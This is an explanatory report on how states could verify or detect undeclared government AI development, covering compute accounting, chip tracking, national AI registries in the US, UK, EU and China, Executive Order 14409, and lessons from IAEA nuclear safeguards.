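# Detecting undeclared AI development by foreign governments: declarations, registries and their limits

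## What counts as undeclared AI development by a foreign state?

Undeclared AI development by a foreign state is AI work that a government carries out, funds or directs but leaves out of a declaration it owed or volunteered to other states. A declaration here means a state's formal statement of the activities, sites, equipment or people that a rule or agreement covers. The idea comes from arms control, where states that accept limits on nuclear or chemical weapons list what they hold and others try to check whether the lists are true. The verifying state is the one that does the checking, or an international body acting for it, and the inspected state is the one whose conduct is checked. In a two-sided agreement, each government is both.

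No known treaty requires a government to declare its AI development. What counts as undeclared development still matters, because governments may come to want limits on the most powerful systems. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

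### At home and abroad

The more familiar setting is secret work on a government's own territory, whether in a military laboratory, an intelligence agency or a company that takes state money. Foreign police cannot enter, so a verifying state learns only what the inspected state chooses to show and what it can detect without cooperation using its own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which arms controllers call national technical means. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists this case among the violators inspectors would face, describing a national project with excellent security, and perhaps secret data centres, that inspectors may not even know exists. A covert project is an AI project that a state deliberately hides from those who are entitled to know of it or are trying to find out.

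A government's officials, military officers, contractors or funded researchers can also do the work in another country, the host state. The host state can then investigate through its own courts, visa files and employers, although diplomatic immunity puts some people and premises beyond its reach. But it may not know whom a person really works for. A visiting researcher could hold an ordinary university post while also doing undisclosed work for a ministry in their home country, which satellite images would not reveal.

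Nuclear law has wording that covers a state's work both at home and abroad. Under its standard full agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, checks nuclear material in all peaceful activities on a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere" (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). A state cannot escape that wording by moving the work across a border. An AI agreement that covered only a state's territory would miss its personnel abroad and engineers at home who rent computing in a third country.

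### Undeclared, or merely secret

Under the IAEA definition, undeclared activities are those that a state has failed to declare despite an agreement requiring it to, so secrecy alone is not enough. Without an AI treaty, a defence ministry that secretly trains a model for intelligence analysis has broken no duty to other states, and its work is accurately called "undisclosed". If the ministry volunteers a list of its AI projects but omits one, that project is "undeclared", even though no treaty requires the list.

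Even a strict duty to declare has limits, which depend on how it is drafted. The standard nuclear agreement exempts material still in mining or ore processing, but a state that has also accepted the Additional Protocol, a later and more demanding instrument, must report its uranium mines. Leaving a mine unreported is therefore lawful in some countries and a breach in others. A military purpose does not by itself make an activity illicit, since a state may take nuclear material out of inspection for submarine propulsion if it informs the agency and makes an arrangement with it.

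An AI agreement would need its own definition of what it covers, and inspectors could not check compliance with some possible definitions. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues set aside agreements that rest only on beliefs or intentions, because compliance produces nothing that another state could observe. A ban on developing AI "for aggressive purposes" would fail for this reason. A rule about the size of a computation at least refers to a physical event that takes place in a building, on equipment that someone had to buy.

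### What development consists of, and what it leaves outside the building

Harack and colleagues identify three direct inputs to AI development: data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a working model) and computing hardware. All three depend on skilled people, and the hardware also needs electricity and cooling. Developers use these inputs to train a model, adjust its behaviour (fine-tuning), test it and put it to use.

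Some inputs are much easier for outsiders to see than others. Scher judges that chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint. Chips are made, sold and shipped, and data centres draw power and need cooling equipment, which is often visible from above. People leave fainter traces, such as hiring, payments, publications and conference talks, but the group is small enough that watching it is conceivable. Scher cites estimates ranging from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer, and he considers tens of thousands reasonable. Data and code can cross a border on a drive or a cable without leaving a trace. Testing runs on the same kind of machines as the rest of the work. Use is sometimes visible, when a product appears or an army fields a weapon, but only after development is over.

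H100-equivalents measure a site's computing capacity. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computing a training run used. The difference matters for concealment because a developer can use fewer chips for longer. Eight chips running for thirty days do about as much work as 240 chips running for one day. Electrical power, in megawatts (MW), links computing capacity to what a satellite can detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and report that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above that size but may fail below it.

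Proposed agreements commonly use such units to set a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a state must declare an activity, submit it to monitoring or stop it. Nuclear inspectors use a loosely similar measure called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which they cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. The IAEA figure for plutonium is 8 kg. A threshold for AI would be much less settled. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the computing needed for a dangerous capability may fall over time, so a threshold that covered every worrying project in one year could miss some a few years later.

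### Why a model is harder to declare than a missile

Two governments that agree on how many missiles each may keep have physical objects to count. Warships were even easier to track. Harack and colleagues note that the naval agreements of the early twentieth century needed no cooperative inspection because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup.

Counting equipment reveals much less about AI development. Any suitable chip can carry out any of the relevant computations, so even a complete count of the machines in a data centre would not show whether they had trained a weather model, a commercial chatbot or a system for selecting targets. Counting staff has a similar limit, because they can move from a civil project to a military one within the same workplace. A government could therefore truthfully declare every chip and engineer without disclosing the project that worried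 its neighbours.

A state can declare where it keeps a model and still hold copies elsewhere. Unlike a missile, a model is a file that can be copied without leaving its original location, and Scher describes AI systems as trivially copyable. If a state deletes a forbidden model in front of foreign witnesses, they can confirm only that one copy is gone. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data, and the numbers that make up a model pose the same problem. An inspector also cannot tell from a finished model alone where it was trained, because without further information nobody can tell which hardware performed a given computation.

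Developers can also spread one training run over several data centres. Harack and colleagues cite Google's Gemini models as an example and assume, for planning purposes, that this will lose little efficiency. A declaration that lists each building separately could therefore be accurate about every site and still conceal the project as a whole.

Harack and colleagues, however, argue that AI is drastically easier to verify than cyber weapons, which someone in any country might build with a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. They estimate that training an AI system of even middling significance costs at least tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That comparison is fair for training a whole system, but the research behind it can be done on a far smaller scale. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3, from the American company Meta, and DeepSeek-V3,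 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total, for around half of these innovations. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so developers who want to push the frontier will probably need more chips eventually and become easier to detect.

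### Correctness, completeness and the proof of a negative

Inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared items are as the state described them, and complete, meaning that the state declared everything it should have.

The IAEA began to focus in earnest on whether states' declarations were complete only after undeclared nuclear material and activities came to light at undeclared locations in some states with full agreements. Its inspectors had concentrated on nuclear material at declared facilities. In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen its ability to check completeness as well as correctness. This led in 1997 to the model text of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

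Verifying what a state has declared is still different from establishing that it has declared everything. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared. This doesn't mean the agency was accusing those states of hiding anything. But it first drew the broader conclusion in 1999, and 25 years later it could not yet do so for these 61 states, even with a physical substance to measure, inspectors on the ground and its strongest standard tools.

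Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, whereas proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of several kinds. A state can give a convincing account of what a known team does, but it would struggle to show that no other team exists. The IAEA concedes that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible" assurance instead. A government with something to hide is the least likely to cooperate, yet the IAEA has also stated that nobody can deal with completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned.

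It helps to split the claim that a state has no undeclared AI development into smaller claims. For large-scale computing (thousands of AI chips in use for several months), Baker and colleagues distinguish the claim that known data centres have no unexplained use from the claim that there are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for a violation. The first can be tested through compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this works. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors confirm the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

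The second claim depends on knowing how many chips exist and who has them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole; the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even the low end of that range would fill dozens of sites with 10,000 chips each, though an unknown owner is not necessarily running a covert project.

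### Staff lists, registries and counterpart exchanges

A verifying state can compare its own evidence with records such as staff lists and registries. A staff list, which one state gives to another or to an inspecting body, names the personnel of a programme or mission. It is most relevant to work abroad, where the question is who a person is and who they work for. A registry is a maintained list of people, systems, chips or sites, such as the chip-activity register in compute accounting, and may be public or confidential.

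A counterpart exchange is regular direct contact between matching officials, officers or scientists of two states, and it can include handing over data and notifications. The United States and China agreed on a contact of this general type in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about incidents, but they do not mention declaring projects. On those terms the dialogue is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces secrecy or misunderstanding, usually without inspection or penalty.

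Spoken agreements give a verifying state even less to check. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed at a meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so neither side has a published text to check the other's conduct against.

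## What do governments now declare about their own AI work?

Several governments publish lists of AI systems for their own citizens and regulators, not for other states. Most of the lists are meant to show people where software may affect a benefit claim, a visa or what they read online. A verifying state can still use them as an official account to start from, with written rules on who must file, what the public sees and what is left out. Work that those rules exempt is undisclosed, but it does not count as undeclared.

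### The American inventories

Every year, US federal agencies must list their AI "use cases", meaning the tasks for which they develop, buy or use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, sets the rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to send their lists to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post public versions by 28 January 2026. The lists had to include systems in development, pilots, working systems and recently retired ones. For twenty everyday uses, such as sorting email, an agency only had to certify that the use exists.

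The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not file. Other agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that covers computer systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. They also leave out basic and applied research unless they plan to turn it into a particular tool for their own use, it already influences decisions about individuals, or they have approved its move into operations. An agency may withhold an entry from the public on legal grounds, such as the exemptions in freedom-of-information law, but not to avoid embarrassment. OMB still receives the withheld entries.

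GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, left the Defense Department out of its review of the inventories of agencies that use generative AI because of these exemptions. An agency that lets a system run without a required safeguard must still publish a summary of that waiver, and OMB excuses only the intelligence agencies.

OMB published the combined 2025 list on 14 April 2026. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, about half of them deployed or in pilots, and reports a rise of 105% in a year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a rise of 70% for the same list. The percentages differ because they are based on different totals for 2024. OMB first published 1,757 uses for that year, but several agencies had struggled to meet the deadline, and FedScoop reports that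 the updated total reached 2,133, several hundred more than in the first edition.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in activity. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much. It had started to include research and development that it had previously left out. The FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis software, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. That does not prove that the FBI stopped using it, since agencies may remove entries that no longer meet the criteria. Some agencies also fail to keep the identification numbers that would let readers follow an entry from year to year.

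The form has fields for who built a system, what data went into it and whether it includes custom code, but none for the computing used in training, the number of chips, the location of the hardware or the size of the team. Even a complete and truthful inventory would therefore give a foreign government almost no information for compute accounting.

President Trump changed the rules for the exempt part of the government in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration memorandum and its associated guidance, which had directed national security agencies to keep internal inventories of their high-impact AI uses. The new memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a policy with its own reporting requirements and to issue a classified annex. It does not require them to publish the resulting reports. It also orders the Director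 of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States.

### Britain's transparency records

British departments publish a separate record for each tool under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government made mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published that December, requires a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Departments don't have to file until a tool reaches a pilot, and they usually don't have to file for analytical models that support general policy.

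The Ministry of Defence is among the departments that must file, so the British rule is broader on paper than the American one. In practice the test of public effect excludes most military work, since a system that plans logistics or analyses radar signals is not normally used to make decisions about members of the public. According to Computer Weekly, one tool the ministry has published is a writing assistant. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, including the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, have no duty to file.

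If a British government department can admit that a tool exists but not explain it fully, it publishes a record and may mark the missing field "EXEMPT: National security", which shows readers where information has been withheld. If it would refuse to confirm or deny that the tool exists, it publishes no record, so outsiders cannot tell from the published records whether the tool was ever built.

Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) says officials asked each organisation to map all its tools within the scope of the policy. By April 2026 there were 125 published records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. It reports that departments met a target to publish records for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March 2025. This claim of completeness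 covers only tools that the departments had found themselves and judged to be in scope. The total can't sensibly be compared with the American 3,611, because the United States counts internal uses and early development that Britain leaves out.

A British member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the government keeps, or plans to keep, a register of AI systems across government. The minister pointed to these transparency records in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), and did not mention a fuller internal list.

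### The European Union's database

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. The provider (usually the company that sells the system) must register each system before putting it on the market or into service. A public authority that wants to use the system must also register that use. Foreign companies have the same duty, because the Act's scope provision, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers wherever they are established.

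Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. If an army shares a system with a civilian police force, the exemption does not cover the police use. Article 2 also excludes systems built solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market.

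The EU AI Act covers systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, but their entries go into a secure section of the database that only the European Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can access. High-risk systems in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. A foreign analyst therefore cannot infer from the absence of a border-control system in the public database that a government has none.

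The database will also fill up later than lawmakers first planned. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, the kind the database covers.

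The Commission also proposed dropping registration for systems of a listed type that their providers judge not to be high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the proposal failed and that lawmakers only simplified the information required. Providers that claim the exception must therefore still put the claim on record, which helps anyone checking the database.

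A separate part of the Act comes closer to the declarations that arms controllers would want. A company whose general-purpose model used more than 10^25 FLOP in training must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. But the notification rule applies to companies that put models on the European market, so it does not cover a defence ministry training a model for its own use.

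### China's filings

Chinese rules also depend on whether a service reaches the public. Since March 2022, companies that use algorithms to recommend or rank online content have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's assessment of its risks. The regulator publishes a short version with the company's name and a description of what the algorithm does. Rules on synthetic media in 2023 extended filing to firms that supply the underlying technology, so some companies appear on the lists without running a consumer service.

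China has had separate rules for generative AI since August 2023. A provider whose public service could shape opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm. The regulator reported that 302 generative services had completed the national process by the end of 2024. The resulting lists help outsiders see which Chinese companies offer which products, and sometimes which firm supplies another.

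The 2023 measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A firm that runs a popular chatbot has to file for it, but these rules require no entry if the army installs the same model on a closed network. A military laboratory that trains its own model does not have to file either, however large the model. The Chinese lists therefore cover consumer products most fully and government projects least.

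### Executive Order 14409 and models that stay inside the laboratory

The American inventories describe what agencies do with AI, but private companies train the most capable American models. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary way for those companies to show their models to the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

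Officials finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August and have kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model. The framework had not been published as of 13 October. The unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

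The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly. Participation is voluntary, but refusing may be hard. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) argues that companies probably comply because resisting would be worse for them, and notes that an export control order had shut down Anthropic's leading models for nineteen days. Such pressure may bring in more models, but outsiders cannot tell from it which ones are covered.

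The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that the order misses the most capable models. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and the institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that these internal models were about two months ahead of public ones as of early 2026. The access period ends with a planned release, so a company that keeps a model for its own researchers may never trigger it. As an example, the institute says the government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, a company that has released no models.

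The order's wording mostly supports this argument. The provision on access depends on a planned release. The provision that lets developers ask about models under development might reach further, and the institute concedes that it is unclear whether this includes testing or access. It offers the administration three remedies:

- read the existing voluntary framework as covering any model that matches or beats the company's best, whatever its stage of development
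- require companies to hand such models over for testing as soon as they reach that level
- have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their internal models' test scores, weaknesses and use of computing power

Only the last of these would produce something like an ongoing declaration. California already requires a version of it. Under SB 53, a 2025 state law, large developers send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public does not see the summaries.

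The order has more basic limits as a way to detect foreign government projects. Under it, companies report to their own government in confidence. A federal laboratory that trained a model for intelligence work would not be planning a commercial release, and the order would not require it to tell anyone. Other states learn of a test only if a company or an official chooses to mention it.

### What the international texts ask states to reveal

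The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. By late 2024, more than fifty states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. States list nothing in it, so it is not a declaration in the arms control sense. Endorsing states promise to review the legality of their systems, test them properly and train the people who use them. They also promise to make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. Each government decides what is appropriate, so a state could meet the promise by publishing a policy document that names no system.

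The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a general call to action. The *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 Seoul summit encourages states to exchange information and good practice. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed principles that include sharing information about national oversight where national security allows. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the principles. The information covered by these texts is about how governments supervise military AI. Governments can share this far more easily than a list of projects, but it is far less useful for finding a hidden project.

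In a December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the opportunities and risks and report back. A government can respond at length without mentioning any of its own AI programmes. A year later, the Assembly passed a further resolution arranging informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026.

No international register of military AI systems is known to exist, and none of these texts calls for one.

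### A voluntary register that already exists

The UN Register of Conventional Arms shows what a voluntary system might achieve. The General Assembly created it in December 1991, after Iraq's arms purchases before the Gulf War had shown that a country could build up a large arsenal with little public notice. By the end of May each year, states report their imports and exports in seven classes of major weapons, from battle tanks to missiles. They may also report the weapons they hold and those they buy from their own industry. A state with no transfers to report can submit a "nil return".

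More than 170 states have reported at least once, but far fewer do so in any one year. Participation peaked at 126 states for 2001, had fallen to a little over fifty by 2012 and has stayed well below the peak since. Some gaps are political. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed only in 2007. China's missing reports were a protest about Taiwan's status, so they were not evidence about Chinese arms transfers.

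The Register's main strength is that every transfer has two parties. If the seller reports 40 tanks and the buyer reports none, anyone can see the mismatch. A government that trains a model at home has no foreign buyer or seller whose report could contradict its own. Domestic AI work is more like weapons that a country makes for itself, which the Register covers only through optional background information. Armed drones count as combat aircraft, but the standard form has no place to say how much of the flying or targeting their software does.

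A voluntary AI register would probably have the same weakness from the start, along with others. States would first have to agree on what one entry represents, which is harder for models than for tanks. The Register's history suggests that many governments would take part at first, but it gives much less reason to expect that they would keep reporting, or that states with the most to hide would report at all.

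### What a foreign analyst can make of a blank entry

| Instrument | Coverage | Main exemptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| US inventories | Civilian federal agencies' uses of AI, from development to retirement | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, national security systems, most research |
| UK transparency records | Central government tools that affect or deal with the public, from the pilot stage | Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act; tools whose existence the government will not confirm |
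| EU database | High-risk systems on the EU market or in service, and their use by public authorities; main duties from 2 December 2027 | Exclusively military, defence and national security systems; the public cannot see police and border entries |
| China's filings | Algorithms and generative services that reach the public and can influence opinion | Research, internal use and military systems that do not serve the public |
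| Executive Order 14409 | Leading company models that developers volunteer before release | The government's own models; probably models that stay inside a company; all results are confidential |
| Political Declaration and REAIM texts | Endorsing states' general policies on military AI | No list of systems or projects |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | States' views on military AI | No list of systems or projects |
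| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Transfers of seven classes of major weapons | Software; reporting on domestic production is optional |

A missing registry entry is informative only if the project would probably have been listed had it existed. As an invented example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a civilian agency runs a certain tool, and an 80% chance that the agency would list the tool if it had one. Finding no entry should lower the first estimate to about 8%. If the tool would instead belong to a defence ministry that never files, the entry would be missing either way, and the estimate should stay at 30%. The exemption rules therefore matter more than the length of the list.

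An explicit statement that there is nothing to declare can be false, but it is better evidence than silence because it is a specific claim that other evidence could disprove. OMB requires US agencies that use no AI to say so on their websites, and a nil return to the UN Register states that a country has no arms transfers to report. When a civilian agency posts neither an inventory nor a notice, the analyst should first check whether the agency is late, since late filing explains some of the gaps in the US record.

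If an agency has to file, a missing entry can also mean that officials lawfully withheld it or categorised the work as research. An analyst needs evidence from outside the list, such as a contract notice or a supplier's announcement, to tell which explanation is correct. A similar contract notice from a defence ministry would reveal an undisclosed project, but it would not show that the ministry had made a false declaration.

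These lists record systems, services and equipment, and at most name a contact or a supplier, so they are little help in identifying a government's personnel abroad. An engineer who works for a foreign ministry from a rented office would not appear in any of them, though some host states keep separate registers of foreign agents that might include the engineer.

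## How can a declaration expose what it leaves out?

A declaration commits a government to specific statements that other states can compare with their own evidence. If a government lists 40 laboratories with their addresses and a scientific paper then appears from a 41st, the government has to explain the omission. Without the list, the same paper would not reveal a discrepancy. Even a dishonest declaration can therefore help a verifying state.

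Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that a detailed false report is easier to disprove than a vague one. If Russia reported only its total number of long-range missiles, another state would need to know about many of its bases to show that the total was false. If Russia reports the number at each base, inspecting a single base could be enough.

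A government forced to give details may also contradict itself. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its intended use as acid filtration. The Syrian agency also stopped the deliveries after Israel destroyed a building that the IAEA later concluded was very likely an undeclared reactor.

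### From a declaration to a judgement

The IAEA's Additional Protocol sets out one of the most detailed procedures for using declarations to find what a state has left out. The state makes a declaration, and the agency then compares it with other information, asks about mismatches, seeks access and reaches a judgement. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) describes the protocol as voluntary.

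A state files its first declarations within 180 days of the protocol taking effect and updates them by 15 May each year. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) advises states to write "Nothing to Declare" if they have no entries and "No Change" if the earlier ones still hold. If an update does not mention an earlier entry, the agency assumes the entry is still valid. A state that follows this advice reports a research project one last time as terminated when it stops, so the project does not disappear from the record without explanation.

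IAEA staff then check the entries against each other and against other information, including purchases, inspection results, publications and tips from other governments. Some mismatches have innocent explanations, such as a laboratory that has moved or two ministries that use different names for one project.

For this reason, under the protocol reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the agency must let the state explain a mismatch before it requests access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In every case, it must give the state a chance to respond before drawing a conclusion.

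If the explanation doesn't resolve the question, the agency can seek access. It normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons, but two hours or less can be enough for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting. Inspectors can ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country, for example by wiping a surface with a cloth and testing it for traces of uranium. A state that cannot provide access to a sampling location must try to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means. The state can also restrict what inspectors see to protect secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer the agency's question. The protocol bars the agency from checking every entry "mechanistically or systematically", so a state may list a laboratory that inspectors never visit.

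Finally, the agency judges the state's nuclear activities as a whole, an approach the IAEA (2014) calls the state-level concept. It reports serious unresolved cases to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do. Baker points out that the agency can report a state because it is unable to verify compliance, even without proof of a weapons programme. In practice, though, it seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

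### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors used to tacitly assume that a state's first report on its nuclear material was complete. They checked that the report was correct and then set up accounts for the material, one location at a time. Richard Hooper, who managed the programme that led to the Additional Protocol, described this older practice in the IAEA Bulletin in 2003.

According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared facility. Inspectors measure many containers quickly and a random sample precisely, so a state cannot know which containers they will test closely. The agency has no similarly comprehensive method for finding undeclared facilities.

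Iraq exploited this gap. It had a full agreement with the agency, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities while a secret weapons programme operated in buildings next to them. Accurate accounts for the declared facilities could not have revealed that programme. Baker writes that Iraq nearly succeeded in making nuclear weapons, and that outsiders discovered the programme only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

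Experts explain the original system's lack of attention to hidden sites in several ways. Its negotiators may have expected national intelligence agencies to find and report such sites. They may also have thought that most countries could not build every stage of a nuclear fuel cycle, that wider access was politically impossible, or that inspectors had no good way to detect secret plants. Baker cautions that these explanations usually come with little or no evidence. But the failure in Iraq showed that intelligence agencies would not reliably find and report secret facilities.

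After Iraq, the IAEA began using powers it had under existing agreements, such as environmental sampling. The Additional Protocol gave it the legal authority for measures those agreements didn't cover.

### Declaring research that uses no nuclear material

Engineers can bring a uranium-enrichment centrifuge to an advanced stage of development without putting any uranium in it. Inspectors who only weigh uranium and check the records of it would miss this work. Article 2 of the Additional Protocol therefore requires states to declare research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it uses no nuclear material.

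The duty covers research "carried out anywhere" if the state funds, specifically authorises or controls it, or if somebody does it on the state's behalf. In a sample declaration in the IAEA guidelines, the imaginary country of Ruritania lists a study that its specialists are carrying out at a nuclear centre in neighbouring Uratopia.

An entry gives the project's title, location, objectives, progress, intended use, any foreign partners and the government's connection to it. The location must be precise enough for inspectors to find the site, but the technical description can be general. For research with no state involvement, a government need only make "every reasonable effort" to report work within its territory on enrichment, reprocessing (recovering plutonium or uranium from used fuel) and certain kinds of waste processing.

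States do not have to declare basic research. Under the guidelines, a state should report research if its success would have a direct application and that application would help develop one of the listed nuclear processes. Measuring chemical reaction rates to design a reprocessing plant meets both tests, but similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope does not. Computer simulations count if they help develop a listed process. A government could still label sensitive research as basic, and inspectors might struggle to prove otherwise while the work was at an early stage.

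States must also declare their general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research. The agency can then check whether current work fits those plans. If a country declares research on enrichment lasers but no plans for enrichment, it would need to explain the mismatch. But the duty applies only to plans that the responsible authorities have approved, so a government could leave a plan out of its declaration by delaying formal approval.

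The agency can also compare trade reports. States report exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, and the agency can ask the importing country to confirm a shipment within 60 days. As with the UN arms register, one government's report can contradict another's.

### Reading what scientists publish

The IAEA's staff also read scientific and technical literature. A paper can reveal an author's workplace, equipment, funding and collaborators, any of which might be missing from a declaration. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency collects this evidence. Its Open Source Information System searches the web for nuclear keywords and retrieves scientific articles, news reports, company announcements and social media posts. It collects new items twice a day, labels them by country and facility, and uses AI to estimate how relevant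 each one is.

Analysts responsible for particular countries confirm or discard each item and correct the labels. Krawec reports that they may spend five minutes to an hour a day on this. The agency uses the results in its annual reviews of states' nuclear programmes.

A state can defeat this method by stopping its scientists from publishing, but others may notice their silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American work on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals and warned Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb. He was right, though scientists also stop publishing when they change jobs, lose funding or retire.

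### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa is the leading example of a government that eventually helped inspectors find out what its declaration had left out. It signed a full safeguards agreement in September 1991 and declared its nuclear material and facilities. That year, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete. South Africa had already dismantled its nuclear weapons, and its first inventory did not mention them. Olli Heinonen describes the case in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

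Inspectors used old operating records to work out how much enriched uranium the country's plants should have produced. In September 1992 the agency reported "apparent discrepancies" at two enrichment plants in the balance of uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs. It reported no sign of a weapons programme. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993, and von Baeckmann and colleagues (1995) put the number of devices at seven.

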